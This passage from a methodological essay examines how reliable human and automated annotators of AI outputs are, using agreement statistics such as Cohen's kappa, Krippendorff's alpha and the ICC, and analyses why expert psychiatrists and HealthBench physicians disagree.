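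The distinction is still useful because each cause needs a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, redesign the questions that lead to constructed preferences, fix the instructions or interface that produce artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. To tell the categories apart, they suggest repeating items over time, rewording them, reversing the order, and checking whether answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

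The PRISM annotators were general users, but experts can have non-attitudes too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even sophisticated people may lack stable opinions on questions they have not considered. A cardiologist with firm views about a dose may have no view on which of two equally accurate explanations is better. The seven-option scale described at the start has no option for a tie, so she would have to prefer one answer or reject both as invalid.

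Constructed preferences probably matter more for experts, because professional work often involves several legitimate aims. A psychiatrist reading a cautious reply to a distressed user might think first of safety on Monday and of warmth on Thursday. Both judgements would reflect what she values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A, but a single label does not show that the preference is weak.

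### Wording and order

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7 percent of 281 cases, the same annotator's ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

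The reactor prompts provide the best evidence that wording affected the ratings, since the first version averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7. Two prompts about reverse-engineering software had almost identical averages, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22 percent of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Some annotators must have rated the first prompt higher and others the second, so the differences largely cancelled out in the averages.

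Those annotators might have changed their ratings just as much if they had seen the same words twice. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it cannot separate the effect of rewording from ordinary inconsistency. A developer can measure sensitivity to wording by repeating some items unchanged and rewording others after the same delay. The same design works for order, with some pairs repeated in their original order and others reversed.

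The researchers also looked at four pairs of prompts in which they thought one was clearly more harmful. Annotators rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9 percent of cases. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements with that researcher.

### Inattention and random noise

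Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain the contradictions, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently. This evidence is limited, since someone who guesses on a fifth of items will often pass a short set of checks. The reactor prompts are stronger evidence, because random carelessness would not lower the average for one particular wording.

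Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' errors lean in one direction, so developers can't rely on thousands of labels to average them out or on a better statistical model to absorb them. In PluriHarms, annotators with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower than the others. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6 percent of cases.

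However, this measure of inconsistency is based on how widely a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, adjusted for how that person uses the scale, and not on repeated ratings of the same item. Ratings close to 100 have little room to vary, so people who consider everything in a theme very harmful will tend to look consistent. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the scale. The changed verdict also does not show which group was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

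They also concede that nobody knows how widespread the problem is in commercial datasets or how much it harms finished models. They respond to the complaint that repeat tests cost too much by arguing that even a small set of repeated items would be informative, though they do not know how small it could be. The minimum size matters most for experts because their repeated judgements are the most expensive.

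### Reasons for choices people did not make

Annotators may form their preferences partly on the spot, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far their explanations of those preferences can be trusted. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it as better, and asked them to justify the choice.

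Participants did not report the swap in 91 percent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four. One person had chosen a response explaining how Lucifer came to be linked with the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91 percent figure exaggerates how often people adopted the swapped choice. Wu sorted the written reasons by their content:

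| Content of the written reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 |
| Matched the swapped response | 42 |
| Too vague to match either | 71 |

In about a third of cases, people justified their real choice even though a different response was on the screen. Only 21 percent clearly defended the response they had rejected. The page also made swaps hard to notice because it showed one response without its original label and hid the other. Many professional platforms keep both responses visible.

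The experiment shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of why someone made a choice, which is a problem for projects that audit written reasons. It doesn't show that people would have chosen differently if asked again. Wu acknowledges that professional annotators may behave differently from this sample. A lawyer who had rejected a memo for an invented citation would presumably notice if it were shown to her as her choice, but she might not notice a swap between two competent memos that differed only in tone.

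### Criteria that experts cannot put into words

After nine experts had finished scoring, Lin and colleagues asked them to describe their backgrounds, explain how they scored each criterion, and justify scores for several example proposals. The researchers then tested whether this information helped a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

They supplied the information through model editing, which makes targeted changes to what a model has learned. With only an expert's background, the model predicted the exact score between 20 and 39 percent of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one and made no difference for another. The largest fall was from 31.7 to 18.3 percent, but most were under five points. If the criteria had no effect on average, at least seven of the eight changes would be falls only about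 4 percent of the time. Adding the experts' reasoning about examples also lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, compared with using their backgrounds alone.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on tacit knowledge, meaning skill they can use but can't fully describe. An investor may recognise a weak proposal from many small signs, then explain the score with a general rule about market size. The experts may instead have described standards they had adopted since the original scoring, or come up with reasons for scores they no longer remembered giving.

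The problem could also be the model. Researchers developed this kind of editing mainly to change facts, and a small model may handle a long description of someone's standards badly even if the description is accurate. A more direct test would be to give one expert's written criteria to another qualified person and see whether the criteria helped that person predict the first expert's scores. If they did, the criteria contained the relevant knowledge and the model had failed to use it.

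The experts' inconsistency also complicates the comparison. If they had repeated only 37.5 percent of their scores, a model that matched them 39 percent of the time would have agreed with them about as often as they agreed with themselves. Some of the model's apparent failure to learn an expert's criteria may therefore be due to unpredictability in the scores.

### Changed standards

An expert's standards can also change between the two judgements. Lin and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for their repeat results, since evaluators gain experience and reconsider their criteria. But somewhat more of the changed scores rose than fell, whereas most would have fallen if the experts had all become stricter. This looks more like experts wavering between neighbouring scores than a general shift in standards, although individual experts could have moved in opposite directions.

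A developer can check whether annotators' standards have shifted by having them all rescore the same set of items at intervals. If nearly everyone's scores fall at once, the likely cause is something they share, such as new guidelines or a recent run of unusually good outputs. If one person's scores fall steadily while the others' don't, that person has probably become stricter. Changes in both directions with a stable average suggest ordinary inconsistency.

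Experts sometimes contradict an earlier judgement because the new one is better. An oncologist may reverse a preference after a new trial discredits a treatment, and a test that rewarded consistency would penalise her for staying up to date. Annotators may also contradict themselves because their instructions have changed, as could have happened on InstructGPT when OpenAI changed its priorities for the final evaluations. Developers can distinguish these cases from unreliability only if they record the date and guideline version with each label and ask experts who reverse a judgement what has changed.

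## Measuring agreement between experts

Repeat tests compare an expert's answers with her own earlier ones, but developers more often compare them with the answers of colleagues who judged the same items. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two experts gave the same answer. With three or more experts, a study should specify whether it reports the average agreement between pairs of experts or the share of items on which all of them agreed. For example, if three experts choose between two outputs for each item and the average agreement between pairs of experts is 80 percent, all three agree on only 70 percent of items.

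### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, shows how much of the distance between luck and perfect agreement two experts have covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p₁c and p₂c are the shares of items to which each expert gave answer c. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often the experts would agree if each gave answers at random in those proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, the two law graduates who agreed on 100 of 180 pairs would have a kappa of about 0.11 if each chose both options equally often.

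Suppose two doctors decide whether each of 100 chatbot answers is safe to send to a patient, and they agree on 80. Kappa depends on how often they say yes:

| | Each says yes 50 times | Each says yes 85 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 75 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 40 | 5 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 |
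| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.80 − 0.745) / 0.255 = 0.22 |

The lower figure reflects a real weakness. In the second case, each doctor calls 15 answers unsafe, but only five of those answers are the same. This is a problem for a developer who wants to catch unsafe answers, even though the doctors agree on 80 percent of answers overall.

With preference labels, kappa can also depend on how the developer records the choices. Suppose two experts compare a new model with an old one on 100 pairs of outputs. Each prefers the new model 85 times, and they agree on 80 pairs. If the developer records each choice as "new" or "old", kappa is 0.22. If the outputs appeared in random order and the developer records each choice as "left" or "right", each label comes up about half the time and kappa is about 0.60. The lower figure measures whether the experts agree on which pairs are exceptions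 to their usual preference for the new model, while the higher one measures whether they agree on the winner of each pair.

### When nearly every label is the same

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one answer is very rare. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, had two medical professors and a chief physician review 207 practice interviews between medical students and a patient simulated by a language model. The experts checked whether each of the patient's 2,350 messages kept to the script of the case. At least 99.8 percent passed, yet kappa was close to zero. (The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters that averages agreement over every pair of raters.)

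Suppose each expert marked four of the 2,350 messages as failures, and no two experts marked the same one. Any two of them would agree on 2,342 messages, or 99.7 percent, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The sample has too few errors to test how well the experts recognise script errors, so the low kappa doesn't mean they are bad at it. A developer could test them by adding messages with deliberate errors and checking whether the experts agree on those.

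The same experts judged whether the patient gave away information too early. They passed 99.3 percent of messages, and kappa was 0.31. Because flags were so rare, kappa is roughly the probability that a second expert would flag a message the first had flagged, so this happened about three times in ten, compared with less than once in a hundred by chance.

If every rater gives the same answer for every case, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records, and this happened with five checklist items. On another item, the raters agreed 97 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.027.

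Some researchers avoid the problem with a kappa that assumes guessers choose every option equally often. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) used Randolph's kappa, which does this. With two options it equals 2p_o − 1, so both pairs of doctors would score 0.60. But it would also give 0.99 to the three experts who never failed the same message. Reporting agreement separately for each answer is more informative. When one doctor in the second case says yes, the other agrees 88 percent of the time, but when one says no, the other agrees 33 percent of the time.

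### Twenty-one automated judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI models with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. For every model, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than percentage agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched the experts 84.9 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement and recommends treating kappa as the headline figure.

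Chance can explain only part of the gap. If "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be 33 percent, and a judge that matched the experts 85 percent of the time would have a kappa of 0.78. With the same 85 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.48, which is typical for the better judges, would require chance agreement of 71 percent. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the doctors' table shows, although Norman and colleagues write that balanced labels raise it.

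The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The percentages leave out pairs that the human experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third implies agreement of about 65 percent, so the judges probably did much worse on ties than on other pairs. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but kappa and the percentages need to cover the same items.

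Norman and colleagues also used RewardBench, which normally lists the better response first in every pair. The human label is always "first", so kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. After they shuffled the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### Ordered scores and missing labels

Cohen's kappa treats every mismatch alike, so on the seven-option scale described at the start, +2 against +3 counts as heavily as −3 against +3. A weighted version gives larger differences more weight. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, does the same for any number of raters:

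$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average difference between labels that different raters gave to the same item, and D_e is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two labels. For unordered choices, the difference is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the square of the gap between them.

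The way a researcher weighs disagreements can greatly change Krippendorff's alpha. Suppose one expert scores four answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 2, 5 and 5. They match on two answers and are one point apart on the other two. Alpha is 0.36 if the researcher treats the scores as unordered categories, but 0.91 if the researcher weighs each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores.

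Alpha also works with missing labels, because it uses the pairs of labels available for each item and ignores items with only one label. This makes it suitable for projects in which each expert sees only part of the data.

For numerical scores, medical researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

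$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator is variation due to some raters being stricter than others. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) describes ten forms of the ICC. The formula above measures "absolute agreement", while "consistency" forms leave out the middle term. If one lawyer scores every memo exactly two points below another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. This difference in strictness doesn't affect which memo wins if each lawyer scores both memos in a pair, but it could if the strict lawyer scores memo A and the lenient one scores memo B.

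| Measure | Suits | Raters | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Choices | Two or more | Allowed |
| Cohen's kappa | Choices; scores if weighted | Two | Both must label each item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Choices | Usually three or more | Same number of labels for each item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Choices or scores | Two or more | Allowed |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | Standard formulas need a complete set |

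Koo and Li warn that the ICC can be low because the items hardly differ, even when raters' scores are close together. This is similar to the rare-label problem. They recommend using at least 30 varied items and at least three raters.

### One rater or an average

An ICC can describe the scores of a single rater or the average of several. The average is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

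$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Suppose r, the reliability of one expert's scores, is 0.27. Out of every 100 units of variance in those scores, 27 come from differences between the items and 73 from error. Averaging the scores of three experts cuts the error to about 24 units, so reliability rises to 27 / (27 + 24), or 0.53. With ten experts, it rises to 0.79.

Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons score 90 chatbot answers for patients recovering from back surgery:

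| Criterion | ICC, one surgeon | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Overall quality | 0.52 | 0.77 |

These figures fit the formula but don't confirm it, because researchers calculate both versions of the ICC from the same scores. The averaged figure predicts how closely the mean scores would match if three similar surgeons replaced these three. The values for accuracy may be low partly because the surgeons rated most answers as accurate, so the scores varied little.

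A study that reports only the reliability of its raters' averaged scores can make unreliable raters look reliable. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* reported ICCs for both averaged scores and a single rater. For how well handlers controlled their dogs, the ICC was 0.752 for averaged scores, above the study's cut-off of 0.7, but only 0.168 for a single rater. The scores of one pair of raters had a correlation of −0.66. With enough raters, averaged scores will pass the cut-off at almost any level of individual reliability. If a single rater's reliability is only 0.05, the average of 57 raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75.

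Koo and Li advise choosing the version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that matches how people will use the scores. Yang, Liu and colleagues used the average of their three experts as the reference score for each student interview, so they could reasonably put the averaged ICCs, 0.80 to 0.85, in their main table. They gave the single-expert values, 0.58 to 0.66, in the text. A developer who read only the table and then hired one expert per interview would get much less reliable scores than expected.

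### Bias that survives averaging

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If they all share a bias, the ICC counts its effects as real differences between items. In the example above, 17 of the 27 units of variation could reflect quality, and the other ten a shared preference for longer answers regardless of quality.

| Experts averaged | ICC | Share of variation due to quality |
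|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Averaging ratings from more experts reduces their individual errors but not the length bias they share. If quality contributes 17 units of variance and length bias contributes ten, length would account for more than a third of the variation in even a perfectly reliable average. Researchers can't detect this from agreement data alone, because the ICC would be the same if quality contributed all 27 units.

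Automated judges show the same problem when a developer averages repeated runs. One model that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts on each run (alpha across runs = 0.992). But it chose one position in the pair about 69 percent of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Averaging more runs in the same order would not remove that preference.

### Where "moderate" and "good" come from

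Researchers usually translate these statistics into words. The most common scale for kappa comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary.

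Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and media, has a stricter convention. Researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.8. Carletta's 1996 paper *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* helped to bring kappa and these thresholds into research on language. It also repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the researcher intends to use the labels. The thresholds may also suit some tasks badly. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) describes translations that agreed acceptably on inspection but had an alpha of only 0.35.

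Other scales followed. Mary McHugh proposed a stricter one for kappa, objecting that "substantial" was a misleading word for 0.61 when, in a clinical laboratory, 40 percent of results could be wrong. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* repeats this argument, but it confuses kappa with percentage agreement. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.61 means that raters agree about 80 percent of the time. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of pharmacists' work in German hospitals, used Krippendorff's limits for agreement between raters and a scale by Domenic Cicchetti for raters' agreement with themselves. The same value can therefore earn very different descriptions:

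| Scale | Statistic | Description of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Substantial |
| McHugh | Kappa | Moderate |
| Krippendorff's limits, as the CLEO study applied them | Alpha | Poor |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Good |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Moderate |

Kappa and alpha are not interchangeable, but they are nearly identical when two raters make unordered choices on a large set of items. The scales used to interpret these values differ, so the same data could be "substantial" on one scale and "poor" on another.

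Sampling error also makes it harder to assign a kappa to a category. The first pair of doctors had a kappa of 0.60 on 100 answers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.76, which extends from "moderate" well into "substantial". *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, cites a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on repeating the annotation.

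A developer can also set a threshold for acceptable agreement based on how much harm a wrong label would do. If two experts disagree at random on a fifth of pairs, a thousand comparisons may still show clearly which of two models is better. The same disagreement would be a serious problem if each label were used as the correct answer to a test question.

### Reading high and low agreement

High agreement may mean that the question was clear and the experts knew the answer, as when one of two outputs gives a dangerous dose. But experts also agree when they all prefer longer outputs, learned the same conventions in training, passed a test that selected for the researchers' views, or copied the same chatbot. A developer can test these explanations by reversing which output is longer, recruiting a second panel that trained elsewhere, or supervising some of the work.

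Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Suppose two experts picked at random from a panel agree on 72 percent of pairs and choose each side equally often, which gives a kappa of 0.44. At least three situations would produce that figure:

| Situation | Expert's agreement with her own earlier answers | Where the disagreements fall |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert guesses on a random third of pairs | 72% | On all kinds of pairs, including obvious ones |
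| 56% of pairs are so similar that experts toss a coin | 72% | On the same close pairs |
| Two equal camps apply different standards, which conflict on 56% of pairs | 100% | Between members of different camps |

Gold questions can separate careless experts from careful ones who are facing similar outputs.

Two camps can form because the instructions are vague or because the experts hold different professional views, as the three psychiatrists mentioned earlier did. The agreement statistics look the same in both cases. To find the cause, the developer can ask members of each camp for their reasons, clarify the instructions and have everyone judge a fresh set of pairs. If the camps disappear, the instructions were probably unclear. If they remain, the experts probably disagree about what a good answer is.

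## Why qualified experts disagree with one another

Doctors often disagree in ordinary practice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75 percent concordance overall and 48 percent on atypia, a borderline finding. It also cites field trials in which clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of only 0.28. In 2026, two teams studied why doctors disagree when judging AI outputs. One traced the disagreement to the doctors' professional outlooks, while the other found that which doctor was judging made little difference.

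### Three psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and heavy drinking. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered each message, which produced 360 responses.

Three psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They used a rubric that described what each score meant. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. In the table, 5 is always the best score, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm. The last column gives the ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores.

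| Factor | A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.20 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.26 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
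| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.30 |

All eight values are below 0.40, which is poor on the scale the researchers used. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. They measured disagreement by how far scores typically lay from the panel's average. This distance was 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. It was also 0.60 for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The difference between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points. The pattern is clearer among the ten most disputed responses, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm.

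The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and was fairly content with a response that avoided harm. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and so counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. A chatbot cannot see these, so C wanted it to be explicit about its limits.

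The link between the experts' interviews and their scores is clearest for boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, and explained that a high score required the chatbot to have "reminded the user that they were AI", which few did. A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4.

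### Could better measurement have resolved it?

Jafari and colleagues argue that more training or discussion would not have removed these differences. The psychiatrists had already practised together, they showed coherent philosophies in their interviews, and discussion can only uncover a correct answer if there is one. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers also worry that longer training would produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

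The boundaries rubric gives a reason to doubt the first part of this argument. Under the rubric, a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans is a 2, and one that clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when warranted is a 4. Many chatbot replies recommend a professional without mentioning that they come from an AI. Such a reply meets half of the description of a 2 and half of the description of a 4, the scores that C and A gave.

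Two yes-or-no questions could replace this scale: whether the response includes a disclaimer that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help when needed. A and C might well give the same answers to both. They would still disagree about whether a disclaimer is essential, but the developer could see that disagreement separately from the rest of the score and choose a policy.

Other evidence for three unified philosophies is weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues write that C considered the responses both the most harmful and the least adequate, and treat this as a sign of coherence. But under their own rubric, C's high harm scores mean that C considered the responses the safest. C's view could still be coherent, since a response can be both harmless and inadequate, but it is not the view the researchers describe. They also interpret the near-zero correlation between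 C's empathy and boundaries scores as evidence of a distinct way of thinking. But C gave almost every response the same boundaries score, so there was little variation for the empathy scores to correlate with.

A constant difference in strictness is enough to make Krippendorff's alpha negative. If one person gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any response above another. Jafari and colleagues take the alpha of −0.20 for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low, but a difference in strictness could also explain it.

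The largest limitation is that there were only three raters. Each outlook was represented by one psychiatrist, so we can't tell whether C's standard is typical of culturally oriented psychiatrists or peculiar to C. On boundaries, A and B were only about a quarter of a point apart on average, so a different third psychiatrist might have produced a much higher ICC. The narrow confidence interval around the overall ICC of 0.27 (0.25 to 0.29) doesn't address this, because the 360 responses provide a lot of evidence about these three psychiatrists but very little about others.

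Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels must repeat it before anyone generalises. The result establishes that trained experts with a shared rubric can disagree for reasons they can explain, but not whether the disagreement is irreducible or how common it is.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in professional judgement into three parts. Borgohain and Mariathas apply this division to medical AI. Level noise is a consistent difference between people, as when one doctor is stricter than another about everything. Pattern noise is a person's own reaction to particular cases, as when a doctor who is lenient overall is strict about drug interactions. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might judge the same case differently before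 and after lunch.

In symbols, the score that expert i gives item j on occasion t is

$$X_{ijt} = \mu + q_j + l_i + p_{ij} + o_{ijt}$$

where μ is the overall average, q is how much better or worse the item is than average, l is the expert's level, p is the expert's reaction to this item and o is the variation on the day. If each expert sees each item once, p and o only ever appear added together. A surprising score could reflect a stable view or a passing mood, and no calculation can separate the two. If experts judge some items again later, p stays the same and o changes, so the differences between their first and second scores show how large the occasion noise is.

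How disagreement divides into level and pattern noise depends on which scores the researchers combine. C is far stricter than B on boundaries, but their averages over all eight factors are almost identical, at 3.64 and 3.76, because C's high safety scores offset the low ones. An analysis that gave each psychiatrist a single overall level would show very little difference between B and C.

### 186 physicians

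Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. In each, a physician read a chatbot's response and decided whether it met one criterion. The data cover 34 criteria, 186 physicians and 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

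The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each yes or no from the physician and the criterion, and measured how much of the variation each one explained:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share of the variation is small because most physicians passed a similar proportion of responses. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's share mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others. When the researchers modelled disagreement instead of the yes-or-no answers, the criterion explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation.

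Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8 percent as pattern and occasion noise. This overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't.

The disagreement rate makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation is noise. For yes-or-no answers, the chance that two judges differ is twice the variance within a case. Two physicians judging the same case differed about 22 percent of the time, so

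$$\text{variance within cases} \approx \frac{0.22}{2} = 0.11, \qquad \frac{0.11}{0.181} \approx 61\%$$

Disagreement of every kind therefore accounts for about 61 percent of the variation, and the other 39 percent comes from differences that physicians agree on. Of the 82 percentage points that the model leaves unexplained, a little under 60 are disagreement and a little over 20 are real differences between cases.

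The researchers tried to predict which cases would divide physicians and mostly failed. No two medical specialties differed significantly in their disagreement rates. A model using features such as response length scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, and one using a numerical summary of the full text scored 0.49. Physicians agreed most about clearly good responses, but this is partly true by definition, because a response can't have a very high pass rate if its judges are divided.

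### Missing context

Disagreement did vary with the kind of uncertainty in the user's message, which a separate group of physicians had labelled in a subset of HealthBench. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would resolve it, as when the user leaves out an important symptom or phrases a question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the message | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
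|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect, although the estimate is compatible with anything from an 18 percent decrease in the odds to a 25 percent increase.

The physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, so this result doesn't mean that physicians agree about unsettled medical questions. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can agree that a response should have admitted the uncertainty.

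Missing information is a plausible cause of disagreement because each rater has to guess what was left out. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues that a rater has to imagine who will receive the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. For a question about chest pain, a physician who pictures a healthy 25-year-old will want different advice from one who pictures a 60-year-old smoker.

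The HealthBench comparison is observational, however. Messages that lack information may also require criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the chatbot asked for the right details. An experiment could test this explanation by giving half the judges the missing facts and the other half only the original message. Even if missing information causes the whole effect, the labels explain only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement, so adding context would not resolve most disputes.

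### Large differences between experts, or almost none

The psychiatrists' ICC of 0.27 and the 2.4 percent for HealthBench measure different things, so they do not conflict. A low ICC means poor agreement. The 2.4 percent is the share of variation that comes from physicians' overall strictness, so a low figure means only that few physicians are unusually strict or lenient. The HealthBench figure comparable to an ICC is the 39 percent calculated above.

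| | Psychiatrists | HealthBench physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3, chosen for their varied backgrounds | 186 |
| Experts per item | 3 | Usually 2 |
| Task | Score a broad quality from 1 to 5 | Decide whether a response meets one criterion |
| Reliability of one expert's judgement | 0.27 | About 0.39 |

Both groups agreed poorly on this measure, though the physicians agreed somewhat more than the psychiatrists. Each psychiatrist differed from the others in consistent ways across responses, while most disagreements between physicians seemed specific to the case.

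The choice of experts probably explains part of the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues deliberately selected psychiatrists with different specialities, theoretical orientations and patients. One unusual person also has a much larger effect on the result in a panel of three than in a pool of 186.

The analysis of HealthBench may also hide people like C. Its main model gives each physician one level of strictness across all criteria, so a physician who was strict about disclaimers and lenient about everything else would look average. Borgohain and Mariathas note in their limitations that they tried adding a term for each physician's strictness on each criterion. This term absorbed about half of the variation attributed to the criterion, which would be roughly 8 percent of all variation, or more than three times the share attributed to physicians' overall strictness. Stable differences between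 physicians therefore seem to account for more of the disagreement than the headline figure, though still a minority of it.

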